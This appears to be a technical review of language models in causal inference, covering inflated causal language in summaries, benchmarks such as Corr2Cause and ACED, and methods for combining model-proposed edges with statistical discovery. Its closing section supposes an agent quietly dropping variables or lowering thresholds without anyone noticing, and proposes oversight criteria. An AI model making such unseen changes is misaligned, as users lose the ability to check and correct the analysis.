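A faithful extraction repeats the source's mistakes. Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* (October 2026) describes a study of social science articles led by Calvin Isch and Timothy Dörr at the University of Pennsylvania. The study covered 194,631 articles that used data from a single point in time, which normally cannot establish a cause, and 46% of them used causal language. According to Computational Social Science Lab's *Narrative License*, the university group's page on the work, the share rose from 20% in 2000 to 60% in 2024. In the page's example, an author takes a finding that students who used social media more reported slightly higher anxiety and presents it as proof that social media causes anxiety.

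The researchers used language models for the classifying, which would have been impractical by hand at that scale. But models that summarise papers can make the problem worse. Silicon Canals, a news site that went through the published paper, reports a test of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 articles. With every model, prompts that asked for plain language or real-world significance produced more unhedged causal claims than the abstracts contained. Asking for caution brought the rate down to an average of 5%, although GPT-4.1 did not improve.

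In an earlier experiment in the same study, which is more useful for extraction, GPT-4.1 summarised abstracts that made causal claims from snapshot data, and 99.3% of its summaries also made causal claims. When the researchers rewrote the abstracts in purely associational language, 89.8% of the summaries still made causal claims, so the model was adding them. When they kept the original wording but added a note that the study was a snapshot and could not establish causation, the share fell from 99.3% to 41.7%.

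Telling the model how a study was done therefore worked much better than cleaning up the language. That result is for summaries, not lists of edges, but an extraction prompt can easily include the study design too. A cautious model may then quietly weaken a claim that the author did make, so its output no longer reports the source accurately. Storing the author's wording and the study design in separate fields avoids this. For the social media example, one field would contain "asserted" and the other "single snapshot, no experiment", and whoever builds the graph can decide how much weight to give the assertion.

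## Inferring edges from data and experiments

Measurements can reveal edges that nobody has written about, which training text and documents cannot supply. Experiments can also show an edge's direction when observation cannot. Researchers have tested language models on both kinds of evidence, usually with meaningless variable names so that a model must infer the edges instead of recalling them.

### What follows from a list of correlations

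Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a benchmark called Corr2Cause with more than 200,000 questions. Each question lists the correlations and independences among a few variables, and the model must judge whether a causal claim follows from them. Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, reprint one item, which in shortened form reads:

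```
There are four variables: A, B, C and D.
Every pair of them is correlated.
B and D are independent given A.
C and D are independent given A.
Claim: A and B have at least one common effect.
```

The correct answer is "no", meaning that the claim doesn't follow from the statements. A program produced the labels by generating graphs of up to six variables, grouping the Markov equivalent ones, and marking a claim valid only if it holds in every graph of the group. Eight graphs fit the item above, and C is a common effect of A and B in three of them, so the claim could be true but isn't valid.

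Early scores were close to chance. GPT-4 had an F1 of 29.1 out of 100, the best of 17 models had 33.4, and random guessing scored 20.4. The correct answer is no for about 85% of the questions, so a program that always answered yes would score about 26.

Models fine-tuned on the questions did far better, but their scores dropped when the wording changed. RoBERTa's F1 fell from 94.7 to 55.5 when the researchers paraphrased the questions, and GPT-3's fell from 85.5 to 47.0 when they renamed the variables. Renaming a variable doesn't change what follows from the statements, so the models must have learned patterns in the text that happened to go with the right label.

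### Leading a model through the PC algorithm

A fixed procedure solves these puzzles. The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, handles the item above in four stages:

1. Join every pair of variables with a line, then remove the line between any two that are independent, whether on their own or given other variables. This removes B–D and C–D, and leaves A–B, A–C, B–C and A–D.
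2. Find the colliders. B and D have no line between them but share the neighbour A. If they were independent without holding A fixed, A would have to be their common effect. They are independent given A, so it is not. The same goes for C and D.
3. Direct any line whose other direction would create a loop or a new uncoupled collider. The tests for this are known as Meek's rules. The example has no arrows yet, so they direct nothing.
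4. Check the claim in every graph that the remaining lines allow.

With real data, the algorithm has to use a statistical test for each independence, and the results are sometimes wrong in small samples. It also assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. Corr2Cause removes these difficulties by stating the independences as facts, so the model only has to follow the rules.

Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, turned the algorithm into a series of questions and added each answer to the next prompt. All five models improved, but most scores stayed below 50. The results held when they renamed the variables or paraphrased the text.

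*Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested the same idea on reasoning models, which work through a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. It compared one prompt that describes the whole algorithm with four prompts, one per stage, with a small program passing the results from each stage to the next. The last four columns give the F1 score at each stage, from 0 to 1.

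| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts | Lines | Colliders | Meek's rules | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6 | 79.8 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 48.6 | 65.3 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |

The two larger models made almost no mistakes in the first two stages and lost most of their accuracy at the end, where they had to consider every graph in the class. The better scores took about three times as many tokens. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar did not repeat the renaming test, and both model families date from early 2025, so newer models may well do better.

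Conventional models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning steps, had trouble recovering even the lines. Kadziolka (2025), the thesis version of *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, found that Llama-3.3-70B and the GPT-4 models recovered the full set of lines much less often as the graphs grew. One independence statement about a pair of variables is enough to remove the line between them, but Llama often removed it only after several.

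There seems to be little reason for a language model to do this work, because the program that labelled the questions would answer all of them correctly. A language model is needed only to read the sentences, and other researchers have had models write the graph in a fixed format before answering.

### Is the failure provable?

Roy and Parbhoo argue that the usual kinds of training and prompting cannot fix the problem. Their theorem covers predictors that score an answer by a weighted sum of fixed features. If the size of the weights is at most B, the length of the feature vectors is at most κ, and two answers have features with a similarity of at least 1 − δ, then their scores differ by at most Bκ√(2δ). This bound approaches zero as the answers become more alike. They argue that fine-tuning and examples in the prompt both produce such predictors, and that large graphs produce nearly identical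 texts.

The bound is sound for predictors with fixed features if the two feature vectors have the same length, which the proof assumes without stating. It may not apply to language models, because training can change a network's features as well as its weights. Roy and Parbhoo note that this might remove the obstruction, and their table lists a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model with an F1 of 92.0 on Corr2Cause. That model may have learned the wrong patterns, but it did distinguish the answers.

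Their main example is also mistaken. They state that the chain V1 → V2 → V3 and the fork V1 ← V2 → V3 are not Markov equivalent and require opposite answers. The two are equivalent, like the hospital's chain and fork in the first section, and their own appendix uses the same pair of shapes to illustrate graphs that observational data cannot distinguish. A Corr2Cause claim counts as valid only if it holds in every equivalent graph, so the chain and the fork must get the same label on every question, and a model is right not to distinguish them.

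Roy and Parbhoo extended the benchmark to larger graphs, of 7 to 24 variables, but the correct answer to all 18,000 test questions is no. A program that always answered no would score 100%. Their fine-tuned model averaged 52.2% and their own method 86.0%. These scores measure only how often each answered no, not whether it could recognise a valid claim. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell from 69.7% on the smallest of these graphs to 35.1% on the largest, which they attribute to the theorem. But another of their tables lists 16% of claims as valid for 7 variables, rising to 46% for the largest graphs. If the training questions had that mix, the model may have learned to answer yes more often when the graph is large.

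The proposed remedy is a loop in which a language model first suggests eight candidate graphs. A program then finds the question on which the candidates' predictions differ most, such as whether D changes if someone sets A. It sends the question to the same language model three times, takes the majority answer, and raises the probability of the graphs consistent with it. The paper calls the model an "interventional oracle", but no one performs an intervention. The model has only the original list of correlations, and variable names like A and D give it no further information. If the chain and the fork both fit the list, its answer is a guess. The convergence proof assumes that the answers are right more than half the time, but the loop will assign high probability to some graph even when they are not.

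Roy and Parbhoo report a large gain on the original benchmark, where GLM-5.1's F1 rose from 34.2 to 93.2. The extra questions can't have supplied new causal information, so the gain probably comes from making the model write out graphs before judging the claim, much as the prompts based on the PC algorithm do. The theorem still holds for fixed features. The loop's design also remains sound, with a program keeping the list of candidate graphs and picking the most informative question, but to discover anything, the program would have to answer that question with data or an experiment.

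### Right predictions from incomplete graphs

Simulations can test language models that run experiments. In *CausaLab*, a program generates a causal graph and equations for the properties of a crystal. The model is given measurements of two crystals, changes one property at a time on a third, and must predict the resonance frequency of a fourth. It must also write down the graph. These interventions are weaker than do(X=x), because the model changes a property's base value while the property's causes still affect it. This is like adding a fixed amount to every patient's dose while doctors keep prescribing as before.

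| Variables | GPT-5.2, F1 on edges | GPT-5.2, correct predictions | GPT-5-mini, F1 on edges | GPT-5-mini, correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 100% | 0.889 | 90% |
| 4 | 0.963 | 94% | 0.793 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.913 | 92% | 0.697 | 18% |
| 6 | 0.838 | 80% | 0.628 | 24% |
| 7 | 0.745 | 64% | 0.519 | 16% |

Even the stronger model's graphs got worse with each added variable, and seven variables is a small number compared with the networks in earlier sections.

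In a separate test, GPT-5.2 made accurate predictions even though its causal graphs were incomplete. Given 20 measured crystals with six variables and no ability to intervene, it predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its graphs had an F1 of only 0.47. Every edge it proposed was correct, and it found all the edges into frequency, but it missed about two-thirds of the edges overall, all of them among the other properties. It didn't need those edges to predict a crystal's frequency because it could see the crystal's other properties and needed only the equation for frequency.

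Those edges would matter for predicting the effects of an intervention. In the hospital example, someone who knows a patient's severity and bacterial load can predict recovery without knowing that the drug affects bacterial load, but they would need to know it to predict what would happen if the hospital gave everyone the drug. When GPT-5.2 could intervene as well as observe, its F1 on the graph rose to 0.80, while its share of correct predictions fell to 80%. Prediction accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model recovers the graph.

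### Holding the other variables fixed

Experiments can still give a wrong edge if they measure the total effect instead of the direct one. Suppose a drug lowers bacterial load by 2 units, each unit of load lowers a patient's recovery score by 3 points, and the drug does nothing else. If we only assign the drug at random, the score rises by 6 points. This shows that the drug causes recovery, but the graph has no edge from drug to recovery because the whole effect goes through bacterial load. To find that out, we would need a controlled experiment, which also holds the other candidate causes fixed. With bacterial load at the same level in both groups, the difference in scores would be zero.

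In *Causal Discovery Bench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can infer causal edges from data and experiments. Each simulation has an outcome and a set of randomly named variables, and the model must find the outcome's direct causes. It has a budget for observations and experiments, and an experiment uses more of the budget than an observation. The researchers ran 6,727 simulations with 13 models and counted a graph as recovered only if the model named exactly the right causes.

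Controlled experiments separated strong models from weak ones. On a fixed set of 15 simulations, two of six models ran about ten controlled experiments each time, and the other four ran at most one. Price was a poor guide to performance, since Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 93% of the graphs, more than any of the larger "pro" models in the comparison. The two weakest models named the right causes 13% and 33% of the time but properly tested almost none of the candidates, so they had little evidence for their correct answers.

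The newest models ran controlled experiments without being prompted to. In a version with curved dose-response relationships, GPT-6 Astra ran a median of 9 experiments per simulation and Claude Fable 5.1 ran 8, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none. The typical error in the estimated curves was 0.051 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.074 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.503 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A larger budget did not lead the weaker models to experiment well. With 125 times the budget, recovery rose from 17% to 78%, but the agent mostly tested more variables without controls, and it ran a controlled experiment in only 15% of simulations. Restricting how the models experimented helped more directly. Limiting the number of samples per experiment raised recovery from 21% to 64%. Three models that had never run controlled experiments ran 2.7 to 4.5 per simulation, on average, when given a written five-step procedure.

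Liu and colleagues conclude that the procedure gives models the behaviour but not the capability, because the three models given it scored 87%, 73% and 40%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% without it. But the other two models that ran controlled experiments unprompted scored only 60% and 53%. A few lines of instruction raised two weaker models above both, which seems worthwhile.

Simple statistical scripts did better than most of the models on these tasks:

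| Method | Budget | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Script: regression on observations | 1× | 98.7% |
| Script: one controlled experiment per candidate | 1× | 26.3% |
| Script: one controlled experiment per candidate | 5× | 98.7% |
| Six language models, pooled | median 8.6× | 33.3% |

The models' figure comes from only 48 runs and includes weak models, so we can infer little from it about GPT-6 Astra. The regression also had ideal conditions, because every variable in the simulation is measured and adjusting for the right ones always works. If a hospital has not recorded patients' wealth, the same script could return a false edge with high confidence, whereas a controlled experiment would not.

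### Deciding what to test

In those simulations, the model knows that every listed variable is a candidate and that it should look for direct causes. Real investigations start with less information. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave models a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a bioreactor, with about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals. The model has 15 experiments to find a fix. The names and units are realistic, but a program assigned the causal roles at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses doesn't help.

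A run counted as accepted if the fix recovered at least 90% of the possible improvement and the model correctly explained the cause. GPT-6 Astra met both criteria in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%.

Chen and colleagues built nine kinds of trap into the systems. In one, the observed correlation has the opposite sign to the true effect. In another, a control improves the reported reading without improving the real objective. Models often handled traps that had a single cause, but none repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes, or those in which a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

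The runs failed at different stages. In at least half of their runs, most open-weight models never tested a relevant control on its own. The GPT-6 models tested one in the helpful direction about 90% of the time, but only about half their runs tried a combination and dose that worked. A script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a working fix in 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for GPT-6 Astra, but it was poor at explaining the cause.

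Models did much better when the question named what to compare. A second set of tasks included yes-or-no questions about the effect of one named variable on another, and nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of these correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best on the second set as a whole but almost never repaired a system. The difficulty is therefore largely in deciding which experiment to run, at what dose and in what combination.

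### A comparison with adults

Testing one variable at a time misses causes that work only together. If two drugs clear an infection only in combination, a trial of either drug alone finds no effect, and a careless researcher would delete both arrows from the causal graph. The correct graph has an arrow from each drug to recovery whether either drug is enough or both are needed, and only the equation for recovery differs.

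Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, compared people and models on this problem. Two of four objects control whether a machine lights up. Under one rule either object is enough, and under the other both must be on the machine. Participants could test any combination as often as they liked, and then named the two objects and the rule. The study had 306 adults, a third of whom chose their own tests, and six models with 24 attempts at each rule.

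| | Either object is enough | Both objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who chose their tests | 48 of 51 (94%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The second rule was harder for everyone. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the top human performers, whom they define as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and in its successful attempts at the harder rule it used slightly fewer tests (10.4 against 11.2). The models tested are at least a generation behind current ones.

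The adults who ran their own tests identified the objects under the harder rule 69% of the time, compared with 45% for those who only watched someone else's tests. *CausaLab* reports a loosely similar effect of who chooses the tests. Giving GPT-5-mini a well-chosen series of interventions, instead of letting it choose, raised its correct predictions from 48% to 90% on four-variable graphs, but lowered its F1 on edges from 0.793 to 0.728.

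A program could do this task by listing all 32 combinations of objects and rule, crossing out those that each result contradicts, and choosing the test that splits the rest most evenly. No yes-or-no test is sure to rule out more than half the list, so no strategy can guarantee an answer in fewer than five tests. Someone would have to specify in the program that both kinds of rule are possible.

### Which parts to give to code

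Models are good at interpreting controlled experiments. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 simulations, compared with 9 when the experiments were uncontrolled. In Chen and colleagues' repair tasks, models that had run a working fix recommended it 95% of the time. The strongest models can also choose sensible variables to test.

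The models are less good at using all the data they have collected. Liu and colleagues attribute 94% of errors in the linear simulations to a failure to run the right experiment, but they count only experiments as evidence, not the observations the models had also collected. In runs with enough observations, a regression would have corrected 2,780 of 2,950 wrong judgements. Counting those observations as evidence lowers that share from 94% to 31%. Most of the errors came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the figures describe newer models less well. For that model at least, a script that runs the regression each time the model collects data would fix more errors than a longer prompt about experimental design.

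Models also tend to miscalculate sample size. The usual formula for comparing two groups is n = 16σ²/δ² per group, where σ² is the variance left in the outcome and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. This gives about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If the recovery score has a variance of 4 and a one-point change matters, each group needs 64 patients. Holding the outcome's other causes fixed lowers σ², so an experiment that does this needs fewer patients. In the simulations, the best limit on each purchase was 7 samples, close to the 6.6 that the formula gave.

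Code should also check a proposed graph against the results so far. In *CausaLab*, failed runs mostly ended with equations that contradicted the model's own measurements, with about half the experiments still unused. Adding a step that compared the equations with the data raised GPT-5-mini's correct predictions on four-variable graphs from 48% to 60%. Keeping records also helps some models. Chen and colleagues normally let a model see only its last result and its own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, although repeated runs of the same model can differ by as much.

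The hospital could sensibly use the language model to generate hypotheses, such as that the drug might work through bacterial load and that wealth might affect both treatment and recovery. A program would then compute which comparison could test each hypothesis, how many patients it needs, and whether the results fit the graph. Doctors would have to decide whether the trial is ethical and whether anyone can hold bacterial load fixed. Often nobody can, and the hospital must then rely on its records.

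## Combining proposed edges with statistical evidence

A hospital that has to rely on its records can run a discovery algorithm on them and also ask a language model about the same variables. The two methods tend to make different errors. Kitson and Constantinou ran three discovery algorithms on 10,000 simulated records from each of their 26 networks. Together the algorithms found 80% of the true edges but got the direction right for only 77% of those. The language models missed more edges but got nearly all the directions right.

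Combining the model's proposed edges with statistical evidence is therefore attractive, but researchers disagree about how much weight to give the model's edges. The table lists the options from most to least trust in the model.

| Use of the model's answers | What the discovery algorithm does | If the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | must include the proposed edge | the error stays, however much data there is |
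| Soft prior | gives extra points to graphs with the edge | data can outweigh the error, if they bear on it |
| Causal order | never draws an arrow from a later variable to an earlier one | the true arrow may be impossible to draw |
| Directing open lines | finds the lines, and leaves the model to direct those the data cannot | the wrong direction can force others |
| Search guidance | scores the graphs that the model suggests | the search may miss the best graph |
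| No part in the graph | works without the model, which only explains and assists | no edge changes |

The causal order that Vashishtha and colleagues recommend rules out half of all possible arrows and leaves the algorithm to determine from the data which of the others exist. But if the order is strictly enforced and the model places the drug before severity, the algorithm can never draw severity → drug, and will usually draw drug → severity to account for the association.

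### One edge, with numbers

Suppose the hospital records whether each patient slept well, and a language model is 95% sure that the drug affects sleep. In fact it doesn't. Many algorithms score a graph with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

score(G; data) = log P(data | G) − (k/2) log N

The first term measures how well the graph fits the records at its best parameter values, k is the number of parameters, and N is the number of patients. A soft prior adds a second score, so the algorithm looks for the graph with the highest score(G; data) + score(G; prior).

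The prior favours the graph with the edge by log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94 points. The edge needs one extra parameter, which lowers that graph's score by ½ log N, where N is the number of records. Chance patterns in the records improve that graph's fit by about half a point on average. The average score difference in favour of the edge is therefore about 2.94 + 0.5 − ½ log N, which is roughly the log odds that the edge exists.

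The last column of the next table shows the opposite mistake, where the model gives a 95% probability that there is no edge, but the drug raises the share of patients who sleep well from 45% to 55%. Half the patients receive the drug. Both columns give the probability of an edge after combining the prior with typical data.

| Patients | No effect, model 95% sure of an edge | Real effect, model 95% sure of no edge |
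|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 24% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | over 99.9% |

With hard constraints, the middle column would be 100% in every row and the last column 0%.

A wrongly denied edge takes much less data to correct than a wrongly asserted one. When the effect is real, each patient adds about 0.005 points of evidence for it. When there is no effect, only the penalty for the extra parameter counts against the edge, and that penalty grows very slowly with the number of patients. Overconfidence makes a false edge much harder to correct. If the model had given the false edge a probability of 99.9%, it would take about 2.7 million patients instead of about 1,000 to bring that probability down to 50%.

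A wrong edge direction can persist no matter how much data is collected. The graphs drug → sleep and sleep → drug fit a two-column table equally well, so their data scores are equal at every sample size and prior odds of 95 to 5 stay 95 to 5. The same holds for any Markov equivalent graphs, so even a soft prior determines the direction when the data cannot distinguish the graphs.

### Whether the two scores can be added

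Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, object to adding the prior to the data score at all. They argue that the two belong to different probability spaces, and that only the data score changes with sample size, so one may outweigh the other.

By Bayes' theorem, log P(G | data) equals log P(data | G) + log P(G), plus a constant that is the same for every graph. Adding the two terms is therefore sound if the second is the logarithm of a proper probability, and the prior should count for less as data accumulate. Wu and colleagues point out that some scores are in bits, but this only requires converting units. They also note that the BDeu score already contains a prior, but that prior is over the parameter values within a given graph, so it does not conflict with a prior over graphs.

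Fast algorithms need a score that splits into one part for each variable and its parents. A prior that gives each arrow its own probability splits this way, but a prior on indirect influence (A affects C by some route) generally does not, so some algorithms don't work with it.

The right bonus for a proposed edge depends on how likely the edge is to be true. A programmer who adds 10 points to a graph's log score for every proposed edge is in effect claiming odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of each one. Using the model's stated confidence instead only partly solves the problem, because models often assign high confidence to false edges.

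Wu and colleagues tested soft constraints with GPT-4 on 14 published networks of fewer than 100 variables. They gave the model either carefully edited background text or general text from sources such as Wikipedia. The edited text led to fewer wrong priors, but with both kinds of text the combined score rejected only a small share of the wrong ones. Based on the arithmetic above, this may be because data remove false edges slowly and may never correct a wrong direction.

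They also claim more broadly that language models cannot identify causes, because they predict each word from the words before it, whereas a causal model predicts each variable from its direct causes. In their example sentence, rain wets the ground and so makes people walk carefully. A language model uses the word "rained" to predict "carefully", although rain affects how people walk only through the wet ground.

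This argument does not show that models lack causal knowledge. Any probability distribution can be split up word by word, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, so the split reveals nothing about what the distribution contains. The distribution is also over words, not over events such as rain and wet ground. A doctor who dictates a correct causal graph also produces it one word at a time. Finding out whether a model knows that rain wets the ground requires tests, in which models have done well at identifying the direction of an edge and worse at identifying whether it is direct. In Wu and colleagues' own tests, models recognised causal claims less reliably when other material separated the cause from the effect, which is a more useful warning than their argument.

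### Estimating how far to trust the model

If the model is poorly calibrated, one solution is to estimate how often it is wrong. In *Causal Discovery with Language Models as Imperfect Experts*, Long, Piché and colleagues (2023) use the model to orient only the edges whose direction the data leave undetermined, and assume that it answers wrongly with a fixed probability.

Suppose the records support the undirected graph severity – drug – recovery and rule out a collider at the drug. Three graphs remain: a chain in each direction, and a fork with both arrows pointing out of the drug. They are equally likely until an expert who errs 10% of the time answers severity → drug and drug → recovery. The chain severity → drug → recovery then has a probability of 89%, the fork 10% and the reverse chain 1%. Drawing both arrows would carry an 11% risk of excluding the true graph, which is too high for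 a user who accepts at most 10%. But the graphs with drug → recovery have a combined probability of 99%, so the method draws that arrow and leaves the other line undirected.

With simulated experts who were wrong 10% or 30% of the time, the method kept the true graph at the guaranteed rate. With two versions of GPT-3.5, its graphs moved closer to the true graph, but on Alarm it excluded the true graph even when the user tolerated little risk. Long and colleagues attribute this failure to ambiguous variable descriptions, and also found one version badly overconfident. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but with any model the guarantee would depend on knowing the error rate. They also started from the true equivalence class, which the hospital would have to estimate from its records.

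*CauTion* estimates the error rate for the problem at hand. It runs three discovery algorithms and accepts every pair of variables on which all three agree. On Win95pts, a 76-variable network for troubleshooting, they agreed on 2,754 of 2,850 pairs and were right about 99.6% of those. The program then questions the language model about 30 of the agreed pairs, taking the algorithms' answers as correct, and measures its accuracy separately for existence and direction. This determines the model's weight in the vote on the disputed pairs:

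weight = (a − 0.5)³ / [(a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³]

Here a is the model's accuracy and b is the algorithms' accuracy, and an accuracy of 0.5 or below counts as zero. If the model is right 80% of the time and the algorithms are right 90% of the time, the model's weight is 0.30. The program asks the model about a disputed pair only when its answer could change the result.

The next table shows how many edits each method's graph needs to match the true graph, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model and 5,000 simulated records per network. GES is a standard algorithm that doesn't use a language model. The last column shows the best result from five other methods that use one.

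| Network | Variables | True edges | *CauTion* | GES | Best other model-assisted method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 13 | 22 | 20 |
| Water | 32 | 66 | 39 | 47 | 42 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| Barley | 48 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 57 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 112 | 28 | 40 | 69 |

*CauTion* improves on GES, but by less than it improves on the other model-assisted methods, all of which did worse than GES on the three largest networks. Fewer wrong edges did not always mean fewer wrong causal effects. On Win95pts, *CauTion*'s graph gave the wrong effect for 343 pairs of variables on average, while the graphs allowed by GES's output gave the wrong effect for between 179 and 230.

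The weighting seems to help, since accepting the model's answer on every disputed pair gave worse results on Alarm and Win95pts than a majority vote of the algorithms. The method's weakness is that it treats agreement between algorithms as truth. On Water, only 92.7% of the agreed answers were correct, and the wrong ones, about 34 pairs, made up most of the 39 remaining errors. Hidden common causes could make this worse. If wealth affects both treatment and recovery but is missing from the records, all three algorithms may agree on a false edge between the two, and the method would give the model less weight for correctly denying it.

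Kitson and Constantinou use fixed, equal weights instead. They average 18 answers from their models into a set of probabilities for each pair of variables (an arrow either way, an undirected line or no edge), do the same for the algorithms' graphs, and then average the two sets. A program keeps pairs whose total probability of an edge is at least 0.3 and adds arrows in order of probability, skipping any that would close a loop.

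The mean F1 was 0.760 for the combined graphs, 0.662 for the algorithms and 0.572 for the models. The combined graph beat the better of its two sources on 22 of the 26 networks. Most of the improvement came from correcting the direction of edges. The combination corrected 210 of the 312 true edges that the algorithms had pointed the wrong way or left unclear. The average number of edits fell only from 24.7 to 22.3.

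Equal weights do not change with the amount of data. If the algorithms never find an edge but the models' average support for it is 0.6, the combined support is 0.3 and the edge is added to the graph, whether the hospital has a thousand records or a million. Choosing the best weight for each network would have raised F1 by a further 0.027 on average, but that requires knowing the true graph. Early attempts to choose the weight from the BIC failed.

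*Causal Ensemble Agent* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the language model less power, because the model scores algorithms instead of voting on edges directly. When several algorithms disagree, the model reads about the data and each algorithm's assumptions, then scores each algorithm's credibility from 0 to 10. Suppose three algorithms support drug → sleep at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which averages 0.47, and the threshold for acceptance is 0.5. Credibility scores of 2, 3 and 10 raise the weighted average to 0.59, so the edge is accepted. The weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest support, so the model cannot add an edge that no algorithm found. But the model also sees the variables' names, so it can still favour the algorithm whose answer seems plausible.

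### Unfamiliar graphs and wrong priors

Most of these gains were measured on published networks that a model may have seen in training. Kitson and Constantinou disguised the variable names, for example changing "asia" to "endemic_travel", and found little correlation between how recognisable a network was and how much the combination helped (0.14 and 0.18 for the two prompts). But the model that wrote the disguised names had read the network's definition and the original paper, so the new names may have contained hints.

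An unpublished network is a better test because the model cannot have memorised its graph. *CauTion* introduces one about an airport, with 15 variables and 23 edges. Its method came within 2 edits of the true graph, while the best alternatives needed 5. This is encouraging, but it is a single network, and most people could guess relationships such as bad weather delaying flights. The result shows that the method does not need a memorised graph, but not how well it works when the model knows little about the subject.

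*PRCD-MAP* (2026) learns from the data how much weight to give a language model's prior. The prior raised AUROC by 0.067 on air-quality data and 0.089 on medical data, where the variables had meaningful names. On traffic data with anonymous variables, the gain was 0.002, so the prior did no harm when it carried no useful information. The traffic result does not test a confidently wrong prior, which is harder to handle.

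The effect of wrong priors depends on the method. The soft constraints that Wu and colleagues tested failed to stop most errors. *CauTion* remained the most accurate model-assisted method when weaker models, including Llama 3.1 8B, replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6. A simple method that asks for the whole graph in one prompt needed 13 to 562 edits on Alarm, depending on the model. So measuring a model's reliability first seems to protect against a poor model. A more demanding test would reverse a known share of the proposed edges on an unpublished graph and count how many of the reversed edges remain, separately for directions that the data can and cannot settle.

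### Letting the model guide the search

Wu and colleagues propose using a language model only to help search for graphs, and ranking the graphs with a conventional score such as BIC. The model first removes pairs of variables that it rates as very unlikely to be related. It then suggests changes to the current candidate graphs and, when a loop appears, which edge to drop.

One study tested the parts of its method on ten networks, with 1,000 records each, and averaged the results over 30 runs. Removing pairs of variables with a language model's help worked better than statistical filters on the medium and large networks, but a filter based on independence tests worked best on the small ones. GPT-4 was better at suggesting changes to the graph than two conventional methods at every search budget, while GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 did about as well as the conventional methods.

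Under this arrangement, the model influences the decision more than Wu and colleagues intend. Once the model removes a pair of variables from the search, no edge between them is scored, so the removal works as a hard constraint against that edge. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ directed acyclic graphs, but the paper's searches for changes scored only 200 to 600, and the model's suggestions largely determined which ones. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced different results under the same score, so the choice of model affects the answer.

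*CauScientist* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter check. Its program compares a graph from a discovery algorithm with one from the language model and starts from the one with the better BIC. The model then proposes adding, deleting or reversing one edge at a time. The program rejects any change that creates a loop or does not improve the score, and it keeps a list of rejected changes so the model does not repeat them. The search stops after five statistical rejections in a row, or after as many steps as there are variables.

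On Alarm, the graph that Qwen3-32B proposed alone needed 61.8 edits on average, and the full method reduced this to 17.8. On the five-variable Cancer network, one discovery algorithm found only 35% of the true edges, and the combination found them all. These comparisons do not isolate the model's contribution, because the baselines do not include an ordinary search using the same score, which might have made many of the same corrections.

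The data also included experiments on every variable, so the score could distinguish between edge directions. With observational data alone, reversing an edge does not change the BIC if the new graph is Markov equivalent to the old one. The program accepts only changes that improve the score, so it would keep the direction in the starting graph even if the language model had guessed it.

### Keeping the model out of the graph

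Zheng and colleagues, who want agents to have no part in the graph at all, also worry about small decisions around it. An agent might drop a variable, turn a hint about timing into a constraint, or lower a threshold until a hidden variable appears, without anyone noticing. They propose five criteria for an assistant that avoids this:

| Criterion | Requirement | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | suggestions stay outside the discovery algorithm | the model's remark that illness precedes treatment does not change the graph |
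| Visibility | data preparation, assumptions and methods are explicit | the analysis lists patients left out for missing severity scores |
| Traceability | each result links to its data, settings and decisions | severity → drug carries a note that its direction came from admission times |
| Reversibility | users can inspect and undo each step | a doctor withdraws a constraint and runs the analysis again |
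| User approval | background knowledge becomes a constraint only if a person accepts it | a doctor confirms that staff score severity before prescribing |

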